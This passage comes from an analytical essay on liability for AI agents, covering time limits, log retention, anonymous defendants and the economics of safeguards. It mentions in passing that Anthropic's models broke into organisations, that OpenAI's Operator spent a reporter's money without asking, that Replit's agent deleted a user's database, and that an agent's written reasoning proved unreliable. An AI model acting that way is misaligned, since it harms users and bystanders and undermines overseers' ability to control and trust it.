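Depending on the law, the time limit runs from the defendant's act, from the damage, or from the day the victim discovered the damage or should have discovered it. These dates can be years apart. Suppose the firm in the solvent example carelessly sets up its purchasing agent without an order limit in January 2027. The 1,000 drums arrive in March 2028 and leak that night, but the neighbour does not open the ruined crates until June 2029.

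In England, the general rule for torts, *Actions founded on tort*, gives a claimant six years from when the claim arises. A negligence claim arises when the damage happens, so the neighbour has until March 2034. For hidden property damage, *Time limits for negligence actions in respect of latent damage* allows a claim within three years of when the claimant knew, or could reasonably have found out, about the damage, its cause and the defendant's identity, if that deadline is later. If the neighbour could not reasonably have discovered the damage until 2033, the deadline would move to 2036.

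England also has a long-stop for these claims, an outer limit that applies even if nobody has discovered the harm. It expires 15 years after the defendant's last careless act or omission. If the firm's only careless act was the setup in January 2027, the long-stop expires in January 2042. If the drums first leaked in 2043, the neighbour's right to sue would have ended before any stock was lost.

In California, the neighbour has three years to sue for property damage. California Courts' *Deadlines to sue someone* explains that this period generally starts on discovery if the victim could not have noticed the damage immediately. That would give the neighbour until June 2032 at the latest. California has no general final deadline that applies to such claims regardless of when the damage is discovered, although it has a ten-year one for hidden building defects.

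Some events pause a time limit or delay its start. Time generally does not run against a child, and California paused most of its limits for nearly six months during the Covid-19 pandemic. Under England's *Limitation Act 1980*, if the defendant deliberately conceals a relevant fact, time starts only when the claimant discovers the concealment or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The 15-year long-stop does not protect such a defendant either.

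### The main limits

The table lists the time limits for the claims most likely to involve a program. The CFAA limits come from govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, and the job discrimination limits come from the EEOC's *Time Limits For Filing A Charge*.

| Claim | Time limit | Clock starts | Long-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, private suit | 2 years | The act, or discovery of the damage | None |
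| California, negligence that injures a person | 2 years | The injury, or its discovery | None |
| California, property damage | 3 years | The damage, or its discovery | None |
| California, contract | 4 years if written, 2 if oral | The breach | None |
| California, defamation | 1 year | Usually first publication | None |
| US job discrimination, charge to the EEOC | 180 days, or 300 in many states | Each discriminatory act | None |
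| England, contract | 6 years | The breach | None |
| England, tort in general | 6 years | When the claim arises | None |
| England, hidden damage caused by negligence | 3 years, if this ends after the usual 6 | Knowledge of the damage, its cause and the defendant | 15 years from the last careless act |
| EU product liability directive | 3 years | Knowledge of the damage, the defect and a liable company | 10 years from first supply, or 25 for slow-developing injuries |
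| AI LEAD Act (not enacted) | 4 years | Discovery of the harm and its cause | None in the bill |

Personal injury claims in England have a separate three-year limit, which a court can override. English defamation claims have a one-year limit, as in California. Claims against public bodies can have much shorter deadlines. Someone harmed by a Californian city's AI agent would first have to file a claim with the city within six months or a year, depending on the type of claim, according to the Santa Clara County Superior Court.

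A victim has two years to sue under the CFAA, counted from either the intrusion or the discovery of damage. The statute defines damage as harm to the "integrity or availability" of data or a system, so an agent that only copies files may not cause any. The victim would then have two years from the intrusion, even if it learned of the copying later. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked did not notice until Anthropic told them in July 2026. An organisation that discovered lost records that month would probably have until July 2028 to sue, while one whose data was only copied in April 2026 might have until April 2028.

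Job applicants have the least time. They must normally file a charge with the EEOC before they can sue, and using an employer's complaints procedure does not generally extend the deadline. An applicant may need much longer than 300 days to learn that software screened the application, let alone that it disadvantaged older people. Courts can extend the deadline in exceptional cases, and people who join an age discrimination case can generally rely on a charge someone else filed in time.

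The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would give victims more time. Its four-year limit would not run while the victim was under 18 or unable to understand their legal rights because of a mental illness or intellectual disability. The limit would also pause from the filing of a complaint against "a developer or deployer" until final judgment. Read literally, this would let a victim sue the deployer first and the developer years later.

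### A script can repeat its mistake

If the neighbour's lawyer starts work two years after the solvent order, a script would still reproduce the error. An uncorrected script would also have sent the same order every month, leaving a series of invoices. The cancellation rules in Coscia's 2011 trading programs were still useful evidence when the appeals court ruled in 2017.

An AI agent might not repeat its mistake, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time a claim is brought. The supplier's email and the order would probably survive, but without the log of that run, the neighbour could not show how the email led the agent to place the order. The log would also show whether the agent had asked anyone for approval.

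If the log survives, it can be more useful than any record a script leaves. Many agents record each page they open and each command they give, along with their written reasoning. The reasoning is not always reliable, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5, but the record of actions usually is.

### When the logs disappear first

Companies delete logs to save money and protect privacy. In 2025, OpenAI normally erased most business customers' API logs, which record requests from other software to its models, within 30 days. A company with a similar policy could delete the only record of an agent's mistake before the victim noticed the harm, even though the victim might still have years to sue.

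The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (SpringLex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, 2024). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires something different (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Ben, writing for the software vendor Grepture, notes that deployers will also have to keep theirs for at least six months.

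These duties do not yet apply to most high-risk systems. The EU postponed them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). An ordinary shopping or purchasing agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

The European Union's product liability directive gives victims three years to bring a claim, but a provider may be allowed to delete a high-risk AI system's logs after six months. If such a system injures someone in January 2028 and the victim complains that August, the provider may have lawfully deleted the log in July. The directive's presumption against companies that fail to disclose evidence would probably not help, because it applies only to evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The victim could still ask for the relaxed standard of proof, but would then need other evidence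 that a defect was likely.

Old records can reveal incidents that went unnoticed at the time. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, it might never have found the January 2026 break-in that its first review missed.

No general American law requires the operator of an AI agent to keep logs, but some industries have their own rules. Federal regulations require most private employers to keep job applications for at least a year, which is longer than the 300 days an applicant has to file a charge. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring tools for four years. These rules do not cover a purchasing agent, so the neighbour in the solvent example has no similar protection.

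American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A victim who suspects that an AI agent caused the harm should immediately write to the operator and the provider and ask them to keep the logs, even if the victim takes another year to decide whether to sue. A court can also order a company to keep records. In May 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI, which newspapers were suing for copyright infringement, to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted.

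A company that ignores this duty may face penalties. But a federal court can generally tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before anyone complained would not meet that test, and it would probably not count as deliberate concealment in England.

### A defendant without a name

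The log may also be the only way to find out who ran the agent, because someone who discovers a break-in might see only the address of a rented server. Whether the time limit runs while the victim investigates depends heavily on which law applies.

Under the CFAA, at least in New York, time starts to run when the victim learns that someone has interfered with an account, even if she does not know exactly what happened. In the Second Circuit's *Sewell v. Bernardin* (2015), Chantay Sewell discovered that she was locked out of her email account on August 1, 2011, and out of Facebook on February 24, 2012. She first sued another woman and several unnamed "John Does", and settled with the woman. On January 2, 2014, she sued the woman's husband, Phil Bernardin, her own former boyfriend. The court held that the email claim was five months late because time had run from the day she learned of the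 interference.

The Facebook claim was in time because the time limit ran separately for each account. The judges admitted that the rule could have "troubling consequences", since identifying a hacker may well take more than two years. Suing a John Doe does not solve the problem, because that court does not let a claimant add the real name after the deadline if not knowing it was the only reason for the delay.

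California law is much more favorable to claimants. Under *Code of Civil Procedure section 474* (Public.Law), they can sue a defendant under a made-up name and substitute the real one later. The law then treats that defendant as having been part of the case from the start.

The California Court of Appeal's *Hahn v. New York Air Brake LLC* (2022) shows how far this goes. Two months after Richard Hahn died of a cancer caused by asbestos, his family sued Boeing and 800 unnamed defendants. Boeing's documents then showed that New York Air Brake had specified asbestos brake pads for the trains at Hahn's workplace. The family named that company more than a year after his death, when the deadline for a new suit had passed.

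The trial judge threw out the claim because the family should have known about the company's role earlier. The appeal judges disagreed, holding that only what the family actually knew mattered, even if the family had been careless in not finding out more. They reasoned that a stricter rule would encourage people to sue every company with any conceivable connection to the harm.

This approach suits claims about AI agents, which often depend on several companies that an outsider cannot identify. The neighbour could sue the purchasing firm and several Does, use the court's powers to learn who built the agent and the model, and then add those companies. The anonymous operator behind the matplotlib incident could also be sued as a Doe if California law applied and the claimant filed within a year. But the claimant must normally serve the papers on the real defendant within three years of filing,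 so an operator who stays unidentified for that long can still avoid the claim.

The EU's three-year period avoids most of this difficulty because it does not start until the victim knows, or should know, of a company that can be held liable. But the ten-year long-stop keeps running while the victim looks for one.

### Does a new model restart the ten years?

An AI agent's provider may replace the underlying model several times during the directive's ten-year long-stop period. The period starts again when a company supplies a product that has been substantially modified, but any lesser update leaves the original deadline in place.

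Suppose that in January 2027 a provider launches a household agent that can only read and sort files. The ten-year long-stop would fall in January 2037. In 2030 the provider installs a model that sorts files more accurately. This probably doesn't move the long-stop, because the improvement was foreseeable and adds no new danger. In 2031 the provider lets the agent make payments from customers' bank accounts, which gives it a new purpose and creates a new hazard. If the provider did not foresee this in its original risk assessment, the long-stop should move to 2041.

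Many updates will fall between these two. A new model might gain abilities that nobody planned, such as finding ways around a blocked command. The customer would have to argue that the update changed the product's performance in an unforeseen way and increased the risk. The provider could try to block that argument by writing a very broad initial assessment, predicting that future models will be more capable and less predictable. That would help it keep the old deadline, but it would also give the customer evidence that the provider had recognised the danger.

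The test is different for high-risk systems. Under the AI Act's own definition, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. These systems' logs must record events that help identify such modifications, but a provider that keeps the logs for only six months may have no record of a 2031 update to show a court in 2038.

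It is also unclear when the first ten years begin for a program that runs in the cloud. Each physical item has its own date of supply. A customer who subscribes in 2032 to an agent launched in 2027 could argue that the ten years run from 2032, while the provider would say it supplied only one product, in 2027.

A script that customers download once and never update raises fewer of these questions. Its long-stop would expire after ten years, or after 25 if it caused a physical injury that was slow to appear, such as gradual kidney damage from a faulty dosing program.

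### Harm from many small acts

A private suit under the CFAA usually requires at least $5,000 in losses within a year, so repeated small harms may never qualify. Suppose an AI agent gets into a small shop's private stock system 20 times a month, and each visit costs the owner $15 to investigate. The shop loses $3,600 a year, so it could lose $18,000 over five years without ever meeting the threshold. Prosecutors, unlike private claimants, can also count losses from related attacks on other computers.

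If each visit cost the shop $30, its losses would pass $5,000 within nine months. The Second Circuit treated Sewell's two accounts separately, but did not decide whether repeated intrusions into the same account each started a new two-year period. If they do, the shop could sue over the last two years of visits even if it had known about the first visit for longer than that.

California already applies a similar rule to some recurring wrongs. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), the owner of a copying business said Canon had repeatedly overcharged him for a leased copier. He had noticed the problem about six years before he sued, but the California Supreme Court allowed him to claim for charges from the four years before the suit. If a purchasing program overpaid by $2 a week for ten years, its user would lose $1,040 and could recover $416 under such a four-year rule.

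In job discrimination cases, the US Supreme Court held in *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002) that each separate discriminatory act has its own deadline. Ongoing harassment is an exception, because the EEOC considers earlier incidents if the last one falls within the deadline. Automatic rejections do not become harassment merely because the same program sent them, so applicants like Mobley cannot use a recent rejection to recover for one several years earlier. But a claim over a recent rejection is not too late just because the employer started using the software long ago, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that applicants could challenge each new use of a discriminatory test.

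A victim has to notice a pattern of losses before bringing a claim, which is easier with a script. If a script overcharges everyone by $2, the error stands out in a spreadsheet. An AI agent might pay $3 too much one week and nothing extra the next, for reasons that look sensible each time. A claimant could argue that a reasonable customer would not have noticed the losses, and rely on a discovery rule where the law has one.

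### Whether records make time limits less necessary

Time limits protect defendants from having to answer old accusations after witnesses have forgotten what happened and documents have gone missing. A complete log of an agent's actions weakens this reason for time limits, because the log is as accurate after ten years as on the first day. When English judges decide whether to allow a late personal injury claim, they already consider how much less convincing the evidence has become and whether the defendant responded to reasonable requests for information.

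But a log cannot replace every witness. It may show that the purchasing agent ordered 1,000 drums, but not what the firm's manager had heard about the agent's mistakes or why nobody set a limit. Witnesses' memories of these things fade as quickly as in any other negligence case. An expert who wants to test whether a safer design would have prevented the order may also need the original model. With a script, the expert could change the relevant line and run it again, even if the author might have forgotten why it was written.

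Delay also makes it harder to judge fairly what counted as reasonable care. AI agents and the precautions available for them change within months, so a court in 2034 might unconsciously blame a firm for not taking a precaution that became common only in 2029. The risk is smaller for a monthly ordering script, because a sensible limit on quantities would have changed little over that time.

The other main argument for time limits is certainty. A company needs to know when it can close its accounts on an old product, and its insurer needs to know how long it might have to pay claims under a policy. Recording a program's actions doesn't weaken that argument. A provider whose agents carry out millions of tasks a day could face claims over any of them, and keeping every log until the last possible claim expired would mean storing a lot of private information about people who had suffered no harm.

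## How delay and missed claims weaken the incentive to build safeguards

Companies can foresee that some victims will run out of time to sue and that others will wait years for their money. Both make liability cheaper, which weakens a company's reason to pay for a safeguard this year when a judgment may come in five years or never.

### A safeguard that pays for everyone but the firm

As Herbosch points out, a company may decline to invest in safety if the precautions cost more than the liability claims it expects. A firm that thinks only about liability buys a safeguard if

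C < Δp × H × s ÷ (1 + r)^T

C is the safeguard's yearly cost, Δp is the amount by which it lowers the yearly probability of harm, and H is the size of the harm. The firm ends up paying for a share s of the harm after T years, and it can earn a yearly return r on the money until then. If the firm always paid in full and at once, the formula would be the same as the Learned Hand test.

Suppose a distribution company runs an AI agent that exchanges files with its suppliers' systems. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent copies a supplier's confidential designs and exposes them to competitors, which would cost the supplier $2 million. Tighter access controls would cut the chance to 1 per cent. Each year they would cost $30,000 and prevent $80,000 of expected harm, leaving society $50,000 better off. Assume the company is liable whether or not it was careless.

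The supplier may take years to notice. Suppose victims discover such harms at a rate of 0.3 a year, so that about 26 per cent of the harms still undiscovered come to light each year. If the law allows three years from the act to sue, 1 − e^(−0.3 × 3), or 59 per cent, of victims find out in time. If 60 per cent of those can prove their case, and they collect 85 per cent of what the court awards, the company pays for about 30 per cent of the harm it causes. With a five-year wait before it pays and a 10 per cent return on its money, the controls would save it only about $15,000 a year in liability, so it does not buy them.

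| Change to the law | Yearly liability the controls would save | Does the company buy them? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | No |
| Full interest for the five-year delay | $24,000 | No |
| Ten years to sue instead of three | $24,000 | No |
| Both | $39,000 | Yes |

The interest would have to match what the company earns on its money. Simple interest at 7 per cent would raise the $15,000 to only about $20,000.

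The $24,000 figure for the ten-year limit is also high, because it is based on payment still taking five years. Under the longer limit, victims who discovered the harm in time to sue would do so about 2.8 years after the act on average, instead of 1.3. If payment were delayed by the same year and a half, the $24,000 would fall to about $21,000. Full interest would cancel out the extra delay, so the longer limit and full interest together would still produce $39,000.

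### The same company with a scripted bot

A script's mistakes are easier to notice and to prove. Suppose, then, that victims discover the harm twice as fast and 90 per cent can prove their case, while everything else, including the three-year limit and the five-year wait, stays the same. The controls would now save the company about $32,000 a year, just enough to justify buying them.

These numbers are invented. A well-logged AI agent could be easier to investigate than an old script, but the company decides how long to keep the logs. Without the controls, its expected liability for the AI agent is about $19,000 a year. If deleting logs early halved the share of victims who could prove their case, the company would save more than $9,000 a year at no cost. Weak liability therefore makes both safeguards and record-keeping look expensive.

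Some losses never lead to a claim because they are too small. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission. OpenAI had built in a safeguard meant to make the agent ask first. Hardly anyone would sue over $31, so even if a million customers each lost that much, individual lawsuits would give the provider almost no reason to repair the safeguard.

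### How long payment takes

Five years is a plausible wait for a claim that goes to trial. In the year to June 2026, the median time from filing a civil case to trial in the US federal courts was 33.7 months, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). Before filing, the victim has to discover the harm and prepare a claim, and an appeal can follow the verdict. Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 and was still waiting for a trial in December 2026.

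Very few civil cases reach trial. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* (2025) lists 355,243 civil cases closed in the year to September 2025, of which 1,462, or 0.4 per cent, ended during a trial. The median time from filing to closing was 15.6 months, but one court in northern Florida inflated that figure by closing 148,428 cases, most of them several years old. In the year to June 2026, the median was 6.9 months.

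Many of the shorter cases end in a settlement, which brings payment forward. But both sides negotiate based on what a trial might award several years later. A victim who has lost stock or cannot work may accept much less than the claim is worth, while a large company can afford to wait. Delay can therefore reduce what the company pays even if the case never goes to trial.

### Six years to a verdict against Tesla

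A lawsuit over Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, shows how long a serious claim can take. On April 25, 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that he bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

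The federal case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, began in 2021. In August 2025, more than six years after the crash, a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory damages of $42.6 million and punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, of $200 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

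At a 10 per cent annual return, about $23 million invested on the day of the crash would have grown to $42.6 million by the day of the verdict. The punitive damages would more than make up the difference if they are upheld on appeal. Tesla could have paid far less by accepting an offer to settle for $60 million, which it rejected, according to Electrek (2026). Electrek calls the verdict the first major victory for claimants in an Autopilot death case.

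A regulator got results 20 months before the jury reached its verdict. In December 2023, after an investigation by the federal road safety agency, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the alerts that keep drivers paying attention while using Autopilot.

The verdict may have made later claims quicker to resolve. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla has settled several cases since then. One concerned a driver who died in February 2023 when his car hit a fire engine in California. Tesla settled it in September 2026, three and a half years after the crash. The terms are confidential, so other manufacturers can't use them to estimate what a similar failure would cost them.

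### Does liability change behaviour?

In the model, people and companies take more care when they expect to pay for harm, and some evidence supports this assumption. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that limiting drivers' liability through no-fault insurance led to more road deaths in American states. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that deaths at work would have been more than 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries through insurance.

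The evidence on products is weaker. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that lawsuits may add little to the safety of widely sold products, because companies already fear losing customers and often have to meet safety regulations. It cites studies of small aircraft, cars and vaccines that found little sign that liability had reduced accidents. But the argument about customers does not apply to a bystander like the neighbour in the solvent example, who never chose the purchasing agent and cannot switch to another.

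Research on time limits for lawsuits has focused more on why the limits exist than on how many accidents they cause. *Statutes of limitations for accident cases* (Baker and Miceli, 2000) models a trade-off in which a shorter limit reduces the incentive to take care but also avoids expensive lawsuits, including some that courts would decide wrongly. Baker and Miceli tested the model on the time limits of 47 American states in 1916 and 1910 census data, and found that it explained the differences between states reasonably well. This suggests that legislatures were making roughly that trade-off, but it does not show that states with longer limits had fewer accidents.

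If the limit were extended from three years to ten, the distribution company would face more honest claims, but it might also face claims from suppliers whose designs leaked in some other way. If the logs were gone, the company would struggle to show that its agent was not responsible, and it would pay lawyers even when it won.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company can also ignore the part of its liability that it can't afford to pay. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard analysis of such judgment-proof defendants in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell explains that someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment as a $30,000 one, because they have nothing more to lose.

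If the distribution company had only $400,000, the access controls could save it at most 4 per cent of that, or $16,000 a year. It would not spend $30,000 on them even if every victim sued and won immediately, so longer time limits and interest would make no difference. Delay makes the problem worse, because a start-up that could pay today may have closed by the time of the judgment.

Shavell finds that negligence can work better than strict liability here. Under strict liability, a careful company still pays for the accidents it fails to prevent, but under negligence it pays nothing. Suppose the company had $700,000 and victims always won at once. Under strict liability, the controls would save it 4 per cent of $700,000, or $28,000, which is less than they cost, so it would not buy them. Under negligence, they would remove the whole 5 per cent risk of liability and save it $35,000, so it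 would buy them.

The rule matters for richer companies too. If the original company were liable only for negligence, and could be sure that the controls counted as reasonable care, the controls would save it about $19,000 a year instead of $15,000. Either full interest or the ten-year limit would then raise the saving to just over $30,000, but the extra delay from late discoveries would cancel the increase from the ten-year limit.

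Operators of AI agents cannot yet be very sure what a court will consider reasonable. Victims also have to prove carelessness under negligence, so fewer would win than under strict liability. A negligence rule might even discourage companies from looking for risks. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post about the Hugging Face break-in, argues that companies may avoid producing evidence of danger because victims could use it against them. Strict liability removes that worry because a company would owe the same amount whether or not it had tested its agent. Another participant points out that companies could defeat either rule by moving dangerous models into shell companies with no assets.

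### Larger awards for the claims that succeed

Courts could make up for missed claims by awarding more in the claims that succeed. If a company pays for only one harm in four, a court could multiply each award by four. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed the general idea for punishments. In the distribution company's case, a court would need to multiply damages by about 5.3 to correct for both the missed claims and the delay, turning a $2 million loss into a $10.6 million award, though doubling the damages would be just enough to make the company buy the controls.

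*Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (Hylton and Miceli, 2002) argues that the simple multiplier does not suit civil cases. A criminal fine goes to the state, but civil damages go to the person who decides whether to sue, so larger awards attract more lawsuits. If an award of $10.6 million made suppliers search their records and hire better experts, far more than 30 per cent of harms would lead to payment, and the multiplier would be too high. The extra lawsuits would also cost money.

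Courts set punitive damages mainly by how badly the defendant behaved, and do not usually award them to make up for missed claims. In *Benavides*, the punitive damages were about 4.7 times the compensatory ones. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to cancel the verdict or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. Whether even that is too much depends partly on how many people with valid claims against Tesla settled cheaply or never sued, which is hard for anyone outside the company to find out.

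### Could liability discourage useful products?

Business groups say the *Benavides* verdict will make products less safe. The claimants argued that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four associations reply that these features were not standard in 2019, and that braking for objects beside the road could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. They argue that a manufacturer may install no safety features if installing one exposes it to claims that it should have installed three more.

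The point about false alarms is fair, because a safeguard can create risks of its own. The rest of the argument is less convincing. General Motors had sold a Cadillac with both a driver-monitoring camera and automatic limits on where its system worked since 2017. A manufacturer that left out such features while its competitors included them would also be easier to sue for negligence. Similarly, although Operator's safeguard failed, a provider whose agent never asked before spending money would be in a worse legal position than one whose agent usually did.

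Even with full interest and a ten-year limit, the distribution company would pay for less than half the harm its agent caused, so too much liability is not its problem. Too much liability is still harmful if it keeps a good product off the market.

### Reputation and court orders

Companies also lose money when customers hear about a failure, often long before a court is involved. In April 2025, a support chatbot at the AI coding company Cursor falsely told customers that they could use only one device per subscription. Haykel reports that many customers cancelled, and that Cursor's chief executive apologised, issued refunds and promised to label AI-written replies. Replit similarly announced better protection for live databases soon after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's records.

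In the model's terms, reputation reduces T almost to zero, but only for harms that become public. Lemkin had an audience and a direct relationship with Replit, but a supplier whose designs leak through someone else's agent may have neither. A large provider might also lose few customers over harm to people who never used its product.

Courts can order a company to stop much faster than they can make it pay damages. Amazon obtained its injunction against Perplexity four months after suing, although the appeals court soon suspended it. The Munich publishers obtained theirs less than four months after complaining to Google. An order that forces a provider to withdraw a profitable agent can cost more than any likely damages, so the threat of such an order may encourage providers to take care.

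But an injunction mainly prevents the harm from happening again. The distribution company could leave out the access controls, wait for a supplier to complain and install them only when a court ordered it to, saving $30,000 a year until then.

### What insurance can add

Insurance replaces a distant, uncertain payment with a yearly premium, which may make managers take a rare risk more seriously. If the premium also falls when a company installs a safeguard, the company gets an immediate reward.

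Insurers' expected payouts limit how much they will reward safeguards. An insurer that knew the distribution company's figures would charge about $19,000 a year without the access controls and $4,000 with them, before adding its own costs. The discount would be $15,000, the same saving that was too small to persuade the company to install the controls. Insurers pay only successful claims and can invest the premiums until they pay, so insurance does not correct for victims who discover the harm too late.

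Liability insurance can help with judgment-proof companies, but they have little reason to buy it. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability. Seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that this person would never have had to pay. This is an argument for making insurance compulsory, as it is for drivers in most countries. Compulsory insurance would ensure that more victims received money, but its effect on care depends on whether insurers can see what their customers do. If insurers cannot, an insured company has less to lose from an accident and may become less careful.

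Insurers can fairly easily check some safeguards on an AI agent, such as a spending cap or a database permission, and they can also read a scripted bot's script. They would find it much harder to tell whether an employee reads the agent's proposed actions before approving them or just clicks "yes". Premiums are therefore more likely to encourage hard limits than good supervision.

Some insurers would rather not cover the risks of AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for other kinds of business policy. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London instead sell separate cover for AI errors. Going without cover gives a wealthy company a stronger reason to prevent accidents, because it bears the whole cost, but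 the victims of a small company without cover may get nothing.

### Requiring safeguards before anyone is hurt

A government can instead require the safeguard and penalise companies that lack it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine the choice between regulation and liability: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

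For AI agents, liability often has an advantage over regulation because a provider knows its agent better than a regulator does, and a rule written this year may suit next year's agents badly. The case for regulation is stronger when the company is too small to pay full damages or the harm is hard to trace. The cost of regulating depends on the safeguard. A regulator could cheaply check whether a purchasing agent has an order limit, but it would need far more staff to assess how safely a general-purpose agent makes decisions.

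Brokers in American stock markets have had a duty of this kind since 2011, under the market-access rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. They must run automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange, and block any that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. They must also review these controls every year and have their chief executive certify them. The SEC can penalise a broker for lacking the controls even if nobody has lost money.

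Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost over $460 million on August 1, 2012, because it lacked adequate controls. It had installed new trading software on seven servers but missed an eighth, which still had old code. Before trading began, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. When the market opened, the old code began sending orders without recognising that earlier ones had already been filled. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to handle 212 customer orders.

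Knight's software was a scripted bot, and Knight itself paid for almost all the harm at once, so neither delay nor missed claims could have weakened its incentive to build safeguards. Yet it had no control that would stop the orders. The model assumes that a company knows its risks and weighs them sensibly, which Knight evidently did not. Raising its potential liability to other people would probably have changed little.

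The market-access rule was already in force and did not prevent the accident either. But in October 2013, less than 15 months after the accident, the SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, in its first case under the rule. It did not have to find a victim, trace the harm or prove what any customer had lost. A regulator that had inspected Knight a month before the accident could have penalised the same weakness before it caused any loss.

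A similar rule could require any program that places orders to have a quantity limit set outside the program. It would apply equally to scripts and AI agents, because the limit works however the program chose the quantity. Such a rule is harder to write for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer, but a regulator could require approval for a few kinds of action, such as large payments and permanent deletions, and leave the remaining risks to liability law.

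### Quicker ways to handle claims

Some tribunals already decide simple claims much faster than the federal courts. Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada took about 15 months from the flight to the decision, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim over the invented campus within about six months of the conversation. Both cases involved small sums and a conversation that the user could show the court. A tribunal would need much longer to find out why an agent opened a supplier's files.

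If the distribution company had to pay after one year instead of five, the access controls would save it $22,000 a year, still less than they cost. If a new procedure also let 90 per cent of the victims who came forward in time prove their case, the saving would rise to $33,000 a year and the company would buy the controls. A procedure that makes evidence easier to obtain could therefore do more to encourage safeguards than one that only brings the hearing forward.

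In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain that courts deal with AI agents slowly and only after the event. They propose a register linking each agent to a responsible person or company, and software that would check the agent's actions against legal rules as it worked and keep a record. A victim could then identify the defendant and the relevant events almost immediately.

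The court would still have to decide what the harm was worth and whether anyone had been careless. The proposal would also do little about agents outside the register, as Blycha and colleagues acknowledge. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator would have been unlikely to register the agent voluntarily. Websites could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but they would first have to recognise those agents, as Amazon has found.

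A compensation fund could pay victims without deciding who was at fault. Haykel discusses no-fault schemes that would pay victims of AI agents quickly, and suggests combining them with liability or with legal immunity for companies that accept outside audits. A fund would suit losses like the $31 of eggs, since customers could claim in a few minutes and the fund's staff could spot a pattern that no single customer would see.

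An AI compensation fund's effect on safeguards would depend on how much each provider paid into it. If every provider contributed the same amount per customer, a careless one would have no financial reason to improve. Workers' compensation avoids this for larger American employers by raising their premiums after accidents. An AI fund could do the same, but it would first have to establish whose agent caused each loss. When one company's model runs inside another company's product, that can take as long as a lawsuit.
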